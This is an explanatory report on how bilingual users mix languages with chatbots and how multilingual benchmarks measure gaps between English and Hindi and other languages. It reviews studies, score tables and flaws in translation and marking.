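*Beyond Bilingual* summarises Choi, Lee and Lee (2023), who found that multilingual users saw conversational agents as partners who spoke one language. People avoided languages they didn't expect the agent to handle, and changed the way they spoke after a failed exchange. If expecting the agent to speak one language keeps people from mixing, they should mix more when a chatbot visibly uses two.

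Geckt, Fricke and Wintner (2025), in *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs*, tested this with Spanish and English. They recruited fluent Spanish speakers living in the United States, 50 for each version of the experiment. Each participant and a chatbot based on GPT-4 played a map game in which one player describes a route and the other follows it. Software changed the language of the chatbot's messages before the participant saw them.

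In the first experiment, the software translated whole messages. When it left them untranslated, participants switched languages from one utterance to the next 6% of the time. This rose to 21% when the chatbot's language varied at random, and to 33% when the chatbot always answered in the language the participant had not just used. Across all versions, about 10% of participants' utterances contained both languages, although nobody had asked them to mix. That is several times the rate in Curaçao and Aruba.

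In the second experiment, some versions of the chatbot used English nouns in Spanish sentences. Participants who saw only Spanish wrote 17 phrases that joined a Spanish article to an English noun. Participants wrote at least 58 such phrases with every version of the chatbot that used them.

A 2020 experiment by Parekh and colleagues, which Geckt and colleagues describe, found similar evidence for Hindi and English. A person and a program each had a list of friends and had to find the friend they had in common. People mixed languages significantly more when the program did so than when it kept to one language. So if Hinglish is rare in chat logs, that could be partly because chatbots answer in plain English or plain Hindi.

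In *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*, Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had 91 bilingual people compare three chatbots that humans helped run behind the scenes. One always mixed languages, one never did, and the third dropped subtle hints of mixing and went further only if the user mixed too. Users strongly preferred chatbots that could mix, and their own rating of their language proficiency best predicted their preference. The hinting chatbot was equally acceptable to everyone but gained less than the one that always mixed.

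Mixing languages did less well in the map game, where no mixed version was reliably more enjoyable than the unaltered one. Random switching between languages lowered enjoyment from 84 to 70 out of 100, and participants found communication harder. The chatbot that always replied in the other language did no measurable harm, though. Geckt and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken this as a courtesy, because the chatbot switched to English for them when they switched to Spanish for it.

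People were more particular about how they mixed languages within a phrase. Spanish–English bilinguals tend to put the masculine article *el* before an English noun, whatever the gender of its Spanish equivalent. They commonly say "el spoon", even though the Spanish word for spoon is feminine, but "la fork" sounds wrong because the Spanish word for fork is masculine.

| Chatbot's nouns | Enjoyment, out of 100 | Difficulty understanding instructions, out of 100 |
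|---|---|---|
| All Spanish | 86.0 | 36.7 |
| English with *el* for feminine nouns ("el spoon") | 84.1 | 25.7 |
| English with *la* for masculine nouns ("la fork") | 74.7 | No reliable difference from all Spanish |

Participants also followed routes more accurately with the "el spoon" chatbot than with the all-Spanish one. Evidently, mixing languages the way other bilinguals do can make a chatbot easier to follow, but mixing them clumsily is worse than not mixing them. Hindi also gives English nouns a gender, so a chatbot writing Hinglish could make similar mistakes.

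The two studies may disagree because their participants differed. About 69% of the map-game participants considered Spanish their second or less proficient language, and Bawa and colleagues found that preference depends on proficiency. *Can code-switching improve the user experience with a dialogue system app* (2026) reports a related result from a test of an app that records speakers of Choctaw, a small American Indigenous language. Participants whose first language was Choctaw were more receptive to a version that switched between Choctaw and English than to an English-only one.

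People who type in a mix of languages don't necessarily want a mixed reply. Participants in the study by Choi, Lee and Lee cared more about whether an agent understood their mixed messages than whether it mixed languages itself.

### The keyboard

Keyboards can explain why people type Hindi in Latin letters, but not why they choose English words. The romanised loan request, with *karz*, is no harder to type on a Latin keyboard than the Hinglish version with *loan*. Hindi speakers use English words in speech too, where no keyboard is involved. English also dominated in Curaçao and Aruba, where script gives it no advantage.

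The keyboard might still indirectly lead people to write in English. Someone who finds Devanagari slow to type and thinks a chatbot won't understand romanised Hindi has only English left. A survey that asked people to choose one reason from the list wouldn't record this combination of two.

Figures on what people type into chatbots don't settle this question. In the survey by Ivanova and colleagues, 70% of writers prompted directly in another language using its standard script, and only a few spelled a language phonetically in Latin letters, as some did with Arabic. But the most popular languages after English were German and French, whose standard script is Latin. Professional writers are also more likely than most people to have learned to type their languages properly.

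### What Indian users say and do

The best evidence on Indian users comes from *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (Smith, Kumar and Denny, 2024), which studied 72 students of an online Python course in India. The students read a piece of code and explained what it did. GPT-4o then wrote new code from the explanation, and an answer counted as correct if the new code behaved like the original. Four of the eight questions asked for an explanation in the student's mother tongue.

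On those four questions, 78.8% of final answers were in English. Far too few students had named English as a mother tongue to explain this. The students gave three reasons for using English: they knew it better as a technical language, they had difficulty writing their native language, and they thought the grader was less able to work from their native language.

Answers that weren't in English were often mixed. One was "Ek list me kitni bar 0 ata hai wo count krne wala function", which means "a function that counts how many times 0 appears in a list". The grammar is Hindi, written in Latin letters, and the three English words are all programming terms. Its Code-Mixing Index is 25, twice that of the loan request.

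Answers in English were right 95.9% of the time, against 80% for answers in the mother tongue or a mix. The students' doubts about the grader may therefore have been justified, although Smith and colleagues point out that students with better English may also be better programmers. Students had 20 attempts at each question, and the language figures cover only final answers, so they don't show whether a student wrote in English from the start out of habit or switched from Hindi after failing.

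"Difficulty writing" could also mean either that the keyboard is inconvenient or that the students are less comfortable writing in their mother tongue. They rated their reading and writing slightly lower in it than in English. People who have studied mainly in English may never have learned the Hindi words for *function* or *list*, a problem that a better keyboard wouldn't solve.

Programming is an extreme case, since so much of its vocabulary is English. An example outside programming comes from CNTI, a research organisation concerned with news and technology, which interviewed 26 people in India who used chatbots at least weekly and had them share their screens while they looked for information. One person typed "today news" into ChatGPT, read the headlines, and then typed "in hindi". Both messages were in English, though the person wanted to read Hindi at least some of the time, so the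 language of a prompt can be a poor guide to the language someone wants in the answer. CNTI doesn't report why this person began in English, but typing two familiar words may have been quickest.

For Hinglish, the effect of the chatbot's own language has the most direct support, from the experiment by Parekh and colleagues. For programming only, evidence from Indian students supports two reasons for writing in English: the belief that it gets better answers and the influence of a task that is in English. The effects of keyboard and status are untested, since none of these studies gave Hindi speakers different keyboards or compared what they type in private with what they type when someone they want to impress can see it. The effect of topic is also untested, apart from the few Urdu and Punjabi messages from medical students in Curaçao.

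The Caribbean design could fill several of these gaps at once. Researchers could have Hindi speakers discuss a job application and a family recipe, in random order, with a chatbot that opens in English for some, Hindi for others and Hinglish for the rest. If people wrote in English regardless of the topic or the chatbot's opening language, habit would be the most likely explanation. If they used whichever language the chatbot opened in, much of the English in today's logs might be a response to the language chatbots use.

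## The same exam in many languages

The Indian programming students got more answers right in English, but the ones who chose English may also have been better programmers. A parallel benchmark avoids this problem by giving a model the same questions in every language, so differences between the people who choose each language can't affect the score.

### How a parallel benchmark is built

Multilingual tests of AI models usually start from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options. Translators put the questions and options into other languages and keep the same answer key.

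Because the subject matter and difficulty stay the same, a gap between the English and Hindi scores reflects how well the model understands the Hindi questions and applies what it knows to them, plus any translation errors. The gap doesn't measure how well the model writes Hindi, because the model only picks a letter. The exams use formal Hindi in Devanagari, so they compare only two of the four forms of the loan request. Separate tests cover code-mixed questions.

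OpenAI tested GPT-4 on machine translations of the MMLU exam. For its later o1 models, it paid professionals to translate the exam into 14 languages, which it said gave more confidence in the results, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) then extended the exam to 42 languages, including English, though the quality of the text varies.

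| Source of the translation | Languages |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's professional translators | 10, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba |
| Google Translate, partly edited by paid professionals | Hindi, Arabic, French and Spanish |
| Google Translate, partly edited by community contributors | 11, including Telugu and Russian |
| Google Translate alone | 16, including Nepali and Somali |

The paid professionals edited an average of 789 questions per language, so most of the Hindi exam is unedited Google Translate output. Singh and colleagues avoided translating with a language model because such models tend to favour their own output.

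### How far the gap has closed

Anthropic publishes a table of Claude models' scores on translated versions of the MMLU exam, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. In autumn 2025, the best model in the table, Claude Opus 4, scored 96.7% for Hindi and 78.9% for Yoruba. In the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.4% for Hindi and 98.5% for Yoruba.

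| Version of the table | Model | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 96.7% | 95.2% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 80.1% | 72.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 96.8% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| June 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.4% | 90.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
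| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The exam changed between the second and third versions. Anthropic was still using OpenAI's professional translation in June 2026 and has since moved to Global-MMLU. The Yoruba text should be the same in both, because Singh and colleagues took it from OpenAI, so the rise from 79% to 98.5% is close to a like-for-like comparison. The Hindi text is different, so some of the smaller rise in Hindi could come from the change in translation.

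Anthropic produced the current scores with every model at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer, and many people will use a chatbot with less. It also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model didn't answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is only 1.5% below its English score, and the true gap could be about twice as large if the model would have got all the missing Yoruba questions wrong and no English questions were missing. But the filters probably blocked much the same questions in every language, which would hardly change the gap.

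Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shows a similarly small gap between English and Hindi. It scores 95 in English and 94 in both Hindi and Chinese on the *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scores 94 in English.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on MMLU in 13 languages and described its language understanding as "generally on par" with that of existing models. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* points out that the version without extended reasoning did slightly worse than the older o3 in all 13. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English, 99.2% in Bengali and 98.4% in Swahili on a corrected set of school maths problems. All these models are older than Fable 5.2.

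The best models now answer exam questions only slightly better in English than in Devanagari Hindi, though many of the writers and students in the previous section believed that chatbots answer better in English.

### What a ratio near 100% can hide

Suppose a model scores 94% in English and 92.6% in Yoruba. Its Yoruba score is 98.5% of its English score, the same ratio as Fable 5.2's. But it gets 6 questions in 100 wrong in English and 7.4 in Yoruba, so a Yoruba speaker sees about 23% more errors.

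The general formula is

extra errors = E × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − E)

where E is the English score and r is the ratio. The better the model is in English, the more a given ratio conceals. With an English score of 80%, a ratio of 98.5% would mean only 6% more errors.

Anthropic's table omits the English scores, so readers can't calculate the actual increase from it. The invented 94% is probably close, because the average across all 42 languages is 94.0% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Fable 5.1.

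Faulty questions would make the relative difference even larger. If 3 of the 6 English errors came from a wrong answer key, the model would lose those marks in every language, and its own mistakes would rise from 3 to 4.4, an increase of 47%.

Guessing inflates the ratio for weak models, because someone who knows no Yoruba can still get about a quarter of a four-option exam right. Haiku 4.5's ratio was 52.7%. If its English score was 85%, its Yoruba score would be about 45%. That is 20 points above chance, compared with 60 in English, so by this measure the model would have kept a third of its English ability, not the 52.7% given by the ratio.

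### Harder questions

A harder exam leaves more room for a gap to appear. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) translates a harder successor to MMLU into 28 languages. Each version has the same 11,829 questions, most of which need several steps of reasoning. Questions have up to ten options, so guessing scores about 10%, compared with 25% on MMLU.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated each question, criticised its own translation and revised it. OpenAI's o3 then reviewed the translations into four African languages and GPT-4.1 reviewed the rest, flagging serious discrepancies for people to check. In 15 of the languages, two professional translators rated 20 questions from each of 14 disciplines. Xuan and colleagues had the Yoruba law questions retranslated, after which every discipline averaged at least 4 out of 5.

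Their scores date from 2025 and cover none of today's leading models.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Telugu | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 80.7% | 78.7% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 73.5% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 66.7% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 77.5% | 66.6% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 74.5% | 72.2% | 65.9% | 53.4% |
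| Gemma3-27B | 66.5% | 58.4% | 55.5% | 55.9% | 32.4% |
| Phi4-14B | 71.5% | 47.8% | 34.1% | 24.1% | 23.1% |

The best Hindi score was already within 2 points of English, but no model in the table came within 20 points in Yoruba. A strong Hindi result doesn't guarantee a strong one in other Indian languages. DeepSeek-R1 scored 2 points lower in Hindi than in English, and nearly 13 points lower in Bengali.

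Reasoning before answering cut Qwen's gap in Hindi from 5.9 points to 2.0. Anthropic's maximum-effort scores may therefore understate the gap when a chatbot answers quickly. But reasoning lowered the smaller Qwen3-32B's score in Yoruba from 25.7% to 18.8%.

Some of the results are hard to attribute to language. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English, 68.1% in Marathi and 45.8% in Japanese. GPT-4o is unlikely to understand Marathi better than English, so something else, perhaps how it formatted its answers, must have affected the scores.

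### An exam for Indian languages

MILU, the Multi-task Indic Language Understanding Benchmark, covers Hindi, nine other Indian languages and English, and includes questions that require knowledge specific to India. In its system card, Anthropic reports average scores across the 11 languages of 93.0% for Fable 5.1, 92.9% for Fable 5 and 89.3% for Sonnet 5.

This is good evidence that the strongest models handle Indian languages well overall, but an average can hide one weak language. If Fable 5.1 scored 94% in ten of the languages and 83% in the eleventh, its average would still be 93%. The average also doesn't show the gap between Hindi and English.

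### Small models still have large gaps

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and small ones can run on a modest computer. The gaps between languages are much larger for these small models than for frontier models. In the table of MMLU-ProX results, Microsoft's Phi4-14B scores higher than Google's Gemma3-27B in English but 11 points lower in Hindi, so English scores alone are a poor guide to choosing a small model for India. Phi4-14B's score drops 47 points between English and Telugu.

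Model size matters more here than whether the weights are open. The large Qwen3-235B is also open-weight, and it had the best Hindi score in the test. Xuan and colleagues compared smaller Qwen3 models. The one with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 80% as high in Hindi as in English, and the one with 32 billion scored 87% as high.

The lowest scores don't measure knowledge. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 40.8% in English, 5.2% in Hindi and 0.6% in Yoruba. Random guessing would have done better in Hindi and Yoruba, so the model probably often failed to produce an answer that the marking software could read. This is still a failure for the user, but a different one from picking the wrong option.

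Small models can also have large gaps between languages on easy questions. On the school maths problems, Peter and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 98.0% in Telugu, but 81.2% in Swahili. Gemma3-12B scored 97.2% in English and 85.6% in Bengali.

These small models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be considerably better. In a single year's tables, the Yoruba score of Anthropic's Haiku rose from 53% to 87% of its English score. But even 87% leaves a wide gap. If Haiku 5.5 scored a hypothetical 90% in English, it would score about 78% in Yoruba, which means more than twice as many errors.

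### American questions in Hindi

MMLU, an American exam, still tests knowledge of American law when it is translated into Hindi, though that knowledge is of little use to most Hindi speakers. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. About 74% of the questions on Western culture concerned the United States, while South Asia accounted for only 4% of the culture labels.

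The American questions weaken the exam more as a measure of usefulness than as a measure of the gap between English and Hindi. They appear in both versions, so they don't automatically put Hindi at a disadvantage. They might do so indirectly if a model was trained on text about American law only in English and answers less accurately in Hindi, or if the references are hard to translate. Singh and colleagues found that scores varied somewhat more between languages on the culture-bound questions. Among low-resource languages, the standard deviation was 6.8 points for those questions and 6.4 for the others.

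They address this by reporting a separate score for questions that need no cultural knowledge. This removes much of the American content but also changes the mix of subjects. Science, technology and mathematics rise from 33% of the full sample to 45% of the culture-free questions, while the humanities fall from 23% to 10%. A model's score can therefore change because the remaining subjects are harder or easier for it. Removing American questions also doesn't add Indian ones, which is why OpenAI built IndQA around questions about Indian culture.

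### Translation errors

A bad translation can make a model look worse in a language than it is. Peter and colleagues corrected such errors in MGSM, a set of 250 English school maths problems that professionals translated into ten languages. One German translation left out the "not" in "How many girls are not in the girl scout?" In another, an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon became five times cheaper. A model that correctly solved the German problem as written would get no credit.

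The marking software also introduced errors. It followed English conventions and treated a full stop as a decimal point, but French and German often use one to separate thousands, so it could misread a correct answer of 2.000 (two thousand) as 2. Gemma3-27B scored only 45.2% in Bengali, mainly because it wrote its answers in Bengali numerals. With better marking and corrected questions, it scored 91.2%.

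GPT-5's results in French show how much of a gap can come from the test.

| Stage | GPT-5's score in French |
|---|---|
| Original questions and marking | 80.0% |
| After better number reading | about 90% |
| After correcting the questions too | 98.4% |

Its English score rose from 97.6% to 99.6%, and the gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions out of 250. French is not a low-resource language, so the initial gap should have looked suspicious.

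However, the correction method biased the results towards a small gap. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most of the strong models got wrong in translation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate these and checked whether models could now solve them. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the original. This is an efficient way to find mistranslations, but it meant revising questions until strong models got them right. The tiny remaining gaps for GPT-5 and Gemini partly result from this. The revisions can't have made the problems trivial, since the smaller models still struggled with them.

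*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Translation errors were associated with drops in accuracy of whole percentage points, even after the study controlled for whether the model answered the English question correctly and whether the English itself was faulty.

Translation errors can also help a model answer correctly. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) found systematic faults in Global-MMLU and warns against translating a question separately from its options. In a language with grammatical gender, the question may end in a feminine form when only one option is feminine, which reveals the answer. This could happen in Hindi, which has two genders. Lost meaning is probably the more common problem. In spot checks of translated MMLU questions, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical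 Viewpoint* (2025) found that "wrong", used to mean that a statement is false, was sometimes translated as a word closer to "bad".

Translation errors matter most when the gap between languages is small. If Fable 5.2 scores about 94% in English, it misses roughly 80 more questions out of 14,000 in Hindi. The Hindi exam is mostly unedited machine translation, and a few dozen bad translations could account for much of that difference, so the gap may have little to do with the model.

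### Exams that have become too easy

An exam can no longer show which language a model handles worse once the model gets nearly everything right in every language. When the multilingual math exam MGSM came out in 2022, Google's PaLM-540B averaged 55% on it. Recent models average over 90%, and after errors in the exam are corrected, most of their remaining wrong answers are on a handful of questions.

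MMLU has 14,000 questions, so at a score of about 94%, chance alone moves a result by only about 0.2 percentage points. A difference of 1.4 points in Yoruba would be too large to be chance, though it could still come from the translation. A result near the ceiling means that language makes little difference to questions of that difficulty, but this may not hold for harder ones. MMLU-ProX could help to settle this, but only if someone publishes results for current models.

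### Choosing a letter

Multiple-choice exams don't test whether a model can write an explanation that a person asking about a loan could follow. A model might understand a Hindi question perfectly and still answer in stiff, bookish Hindi or in the wrong script. Sharma and colleagues saw models put Telugu script into answers that should have been in Latin letters. Anthropic notes in its system card that "output quality varies by language", even though its multiple-choice scores hardly vary.

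An advantage of multiple choice is that software can mark it the same way in 42 languages. Judging written answers requires people who read each language well, or another model whose command of the language may be uneven. Marking went wrong even on the maths test, where the answer was a single number, because of commas and Bengali numerals. A poor exam score is still a useful warning, because a model that can't identify the right answer in Yoruba is unlikely to explain it well in Yoruba. A good score is less reassuring, because explaining a loan in Hindi also requires the ability to write Hindi.

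## Tests on code-mixed questions and instructions

The exams in the previous section compare English with formal Hindi in Devanagari, so they leave out romanised Hindi and Hinglish. Two studies from 2026 tested mixed text, and their differing results can both be right because they used different comparisons. In the first, which mainly compared mixed text with native-script text, adding English words to Indian-language questions raised scores nearly to the English level. In the second, which compared mixed instructions only with English ones, most models did worse on the mixed instructions, and often worse still when the mixing was heavier.

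### Adding English to Indian-language questions

Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) introduced *IndicKLAR*, a set of simple factual questions, such as where the capital of a region is, and tested nine open-weight models on it. It has 2,619 questions in each language, covering 20 kinds of fact. The researchers translated the English originals into 18 Indian languages with Google Translate and used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 to write code-mixed versions for 11 of these languages. The models came from Meta, Google and Alibaba and had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics processor.

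The mixed questions keep the grammar of the Indian language but take their content words from English. For example, "What is the capital of India?" is "भारत की राजधानी क्या है?" in Hindi and might be "भारत की capital क्या है?" in mixed form. The Hindi stays in Devanagari and only the English is in Latin letters, unlike in most typed Hinglish.

The models scored lower in native script than in English, and for some of the smaller models the gap was well above 50 percentage points. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 74.4% in English and 7.1% in Odia. In the mixed versions, the largest models from the three companies came within about 5 points of their English scores on average.

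Mazumder and colleagues also tested Sarvam-1, an earlier model from the Indian company behind Sarvam-30B. It scored 73.7% in English.

| Language | Native script | With English words |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 43.9% | 72.9% |
| Odia | 45.0% | 73.6% |
| Tamil | 51.6% | 73.1% |
| Bengali | 57.5% | 72.7% |
| Marathi | 63.7% | 72.5% |

The native-script scores differ by up to 20 points, but the mixed scores in all nine languages tested are within 1.3 points of each other. If Sarvam-1 still had to read names and write answers in each language, its mixed scores would probably vary more. So the mixed questions probably use English for the names and expected answers too, not just for words like *capital*. In that case, some of the improvement comes from letting the model answer in English.

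It is also odd that Sarvam-1 did worst in Hindi, which has more text to learn from than any other Indian language. Flawed Hindi in the test may be part of the reason. Each question comes from a template with a slot for a name, and a question about the official language of the Kingdom of Sicily contains the phrase सिसिली का साम्राज्य की, where का should be के. Native speakers checked the templates, but errors can appear once a name is filled in. Clumsy Hindi lowers the native-script score and makes the benefit of adding English look larger.

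### Names, letters and tokens

Names matter a great deal in these questions. Mazumder and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions with the name in one language and the rest in another. The results for Telugu are below, alongside the same model's scores in Telugu and English alone.

| Language of the question | Language of the name | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | Telugu | 50.9% |
| English | Telugu | 50.8% |
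| Telugu | English | 63.5% |
| English | English | 84.2% |

Putting only the name into English raised scores by nearly 13 points, while putting everything except the name into English made no difference. Scores were also higher with English names than with native ones in the other four languages tested. The loan request contains no name, so English words may help much less with requests like it.

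The mixed questions contain both English words and Latin letters, and either could have raised the scores. To separate the two effects, Mazumder and colleagues compared native-script, fully romanised and mixed questions. Accuracy was 10–20% higher on mixed questions than on the other two, and romanising alone helped much less. This suggests the models benefit from English vocabulary and not just from a familiar alphabet.

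However, the romanised text was poor. In the printed samples, the models did the romanising. The Assamese for "Byelorussian Soviet Socialist Republic" begins "Bairrashiyaaon Choviyee Soobheet", which would puzzle an Assamese reader too, and a Hindi sample uses many scholarly accent marks that hardly anyone types. The supposedly mixed version of the Assamese question has only one English word, *Soviet*. Its other words have more recognisable spellings, and the model answered it correctly, so better spelling may have helped more than English did. Questions romanised by people would be a fairer test.

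The study also found that models did worse in languages whose questions their tokenisers split into more tokens. Across the 18 languages, the correlation between token length and accuracy was −0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B, −0.69 for Google's Gemma 3 12B and −0.57 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, where −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring these figures shows that token length accounts statistically for about half the variation in accuracy between languages for Llama and Gemma, and a third for Qwen. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the languages, were weaker, and Qwen's was not statistically significant. Tokenisers tend to use more tokens for languages that were rare in their training text, so token length could simply be a sign that a model has seen little of a language.

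### Asking the model to translate first

A model that answers better in English may benefit from translating the question into English first. Mazumder and colleagues tested two ways of prompting for this. In one, the model writes out a translation and then answers, either in the same reply or in a second one. In the other, which they call Translate-in-Thought, the prompt tells the model to translate the question internally and output only the answer. They also tried prompts that asked for a code-mixed version of the question instead of an English one.

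The table shows the results for questions originally in Hindi. In the open translations, the model translated and answered in a single reply.

| Model | Plain Hindi | Silent translation to English | Open translation to English | English question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.9% | 86.7% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.3% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2% | 78.6% | 82.5% | 84.2% |
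| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 17.7% | 74.4% |

Averaged over languages and models, the best open translation prompts added 19 points and the best silent ones added 18. Silent translation is faster because the model writes less. Gemma took 0.25 seconds per question with silent translation and 0.44 with open translation. The smallest Llama model did worse with either kind of prompt, probably because it translates poorly.

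It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from translation, because the prompts that ask for a translation also list the possible answers, which the plain prompt does not. The researchers also had a version of the plain prompt with the list, but their main accuracy table has only one baseline and doesn't specify which version it is. The scores suggest that it had no list. Gemma scored 87.0% on the English questions but 90.0% when it translated the Bengali questions into English first. A perfect translation would only reproduce the English question, so the extra 3 points must come from something else, most likely the list.

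One of the paper's examples shows how a list of candidate answers can help. Asked in Hindi which country Ronaldo is a citizen of, the model answered Portugal, which is right for Cristiano Ronaldo, but the expected answer was Brazil, the country of an earlier star of the same name. With the silent prompt, the model answered Brazil. According to the researchers, Portugal was not among the candidates, so a model that kept to the list could answer correctly without understanding the Hindi any better.

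Mazumder and colleagues also argue that wrong answers become right mainly when the question moves from the native language to a mixed form, and that moving from mixed to English changes little further. Llama 3.1 8B got 1,068 Hindi questions wrong with the plain prompt. Silently converting the question to a mix corrected 534 of them, and silently translating it into English corrected only 64 of the rest. But the mixed prompt was counted first, so it was credited with every question that both prompts would have corrected. The count also leaves out questions that went from right to wrong, and the accuracy scores imply about 84 of these with the mixed prompt.

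Cross-lingual consistency improved along with accuracy. The study measures it as the number of questions a model gets right in both of two languages, divided by the number it gets right in at least one. Identical wrong answers don't count. For Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi's average consistency with the other languages rose from 57% to 78% with silent translation into English. This could be a side effect of getting more answers right. If a model has accuracy *p* in two languages and its successes in them are unrelated, the measure equals

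consistency = p ÷ (2 − p)

This figure rises from 42% to 65% when accuracy rises from 59.2% to 78.6%, as it did in Hindi. The study found an increase of about the same size (23 points), so there is no sign that the model's knowledge became more consistent beyond what higher accuracy alone would produce.

### Adding Indian words to English instructions

To build Indi-RomCoM, Das and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, taking 100 English items for each of seven tasks and replacing some of the words with romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. They made three versions in each language, nominally 25%, 50% and 75% mixed, which gave 8,400 items in all. The tasks include solving school maths problems, judging whether a product review is positive and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

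According to the paper, the lightest version replaces only terms specific to the subject or task and keeps English grammar. The middle version also replaces connectives such as *but* and some ordinary nouns. The heaviest also replaces function words and whole phrases, which makes the grammar mostly Indian. Only this last version is meant to resemble the loan request. The lightest puts Hindi technical terms into English sentences, roughly the reverse of what the Indian programming students do.

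Nearly all of the 19 models did worse on mixed instructions.

| Model | English | Lightest mix | Middle | Heaviest mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.6% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% |

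These scores are averages over four languages, so none is for Hinglish alone. The models generally did best with Hindi and worst with Gujarati.

Most of the loss came with the lightest mix, although Das and colleagues describe the decline as severe and say that it grows with the amount of mixing. Claude lost 5.3 points with the lightest mix and only another 2.2 by the heaviest. Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed after the first drop. Three worked examples raised most scores by 5 to 8 points, but they also helped in English, so the gap stayed almost as large. With examples, Claude scored 74.6% in English and 67.6% on the heaviest mix.

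### How mixed the instructions really were

The versions labelled 25%, 50% and 75% differ much less than those labels suggest. Das and colleagues report a mean Code-Mixing Index of 0.25, 0.29 and 0.36 respectively, and the last two are well below the ranges they were aiming for.

They also use the term in a non-standard way. Their index is the share of English words they replaced, not counting names, numbers and other items they never change. When every word is Hindi, the usual index falls back to 0, but theirs reaches its maximum of 1. The loan request has a CMI of 12.5 out of 100 by the usual formula. By theirs it would be about 88, because *loan* is the only English word left.

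The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table shows the percentage of words replaced.

| Task | "25%" version | "50%" version | "75%" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic text | 85.1% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Completing word analogies | 42.3% | 47.0% | 50.3% |
| Breaking questions into steps | 17.9% | 21.1% | 36.5% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 8.0% | 18.6% | 19.5% |
| Solving maths problems | 8.4% | 9.9% | 15.2% |
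| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.4% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Judging sentiment | 2.8% | 7.8% | 9.4% |

A sample Tamil product review from the middle level reads "Foldable type of microphone with mic marrum micro sd card slot". Only *marrum* ("and") is Tamil. The sample maths problem for Hindi is entirely in English, and only its solution is code-mixed.

Without the toxicity task, the averages fall a lot, to about 13%, 19% and 24%. This task also tests mixed input the least, because Das and colleagues say they mixed only the labels and explanations around the toxic text, not the text itself, though the sample they print is in Hinglish. They conclude from low scores on this task that models struggle to detect harm in mixed language, but the scores can't show that if the harmful text was in English.

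Claude lost 5.3 points at the lightest level, which is surprising because so little of the text changed. Comprehension may not be the only reason. The mixed prompts also include an instruction to reply in the same language and script as the input, which makes the task harder even if the model understands every word.

### Replies in English

Das and colleagues also counted how often models replied in English to a mixed instruction. They classed a reply as English if a language identifier labeled more than 70% of its words as English. In pilot tests, every model defaulted to English unless the prompt told it to use the language and script of the input, so the researchers added this request to every prompt in the main test.

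| Model | English replies, lightest mix | English replies, heaviest mix |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Models trained especially on Indian languages replied in English least often. Airavata-7B, a Hindi model, did so only 16.5% of the time on average. But it was less accurate than most of the others, so keeping to the user's language and answering correctly are evidently separate abilities.

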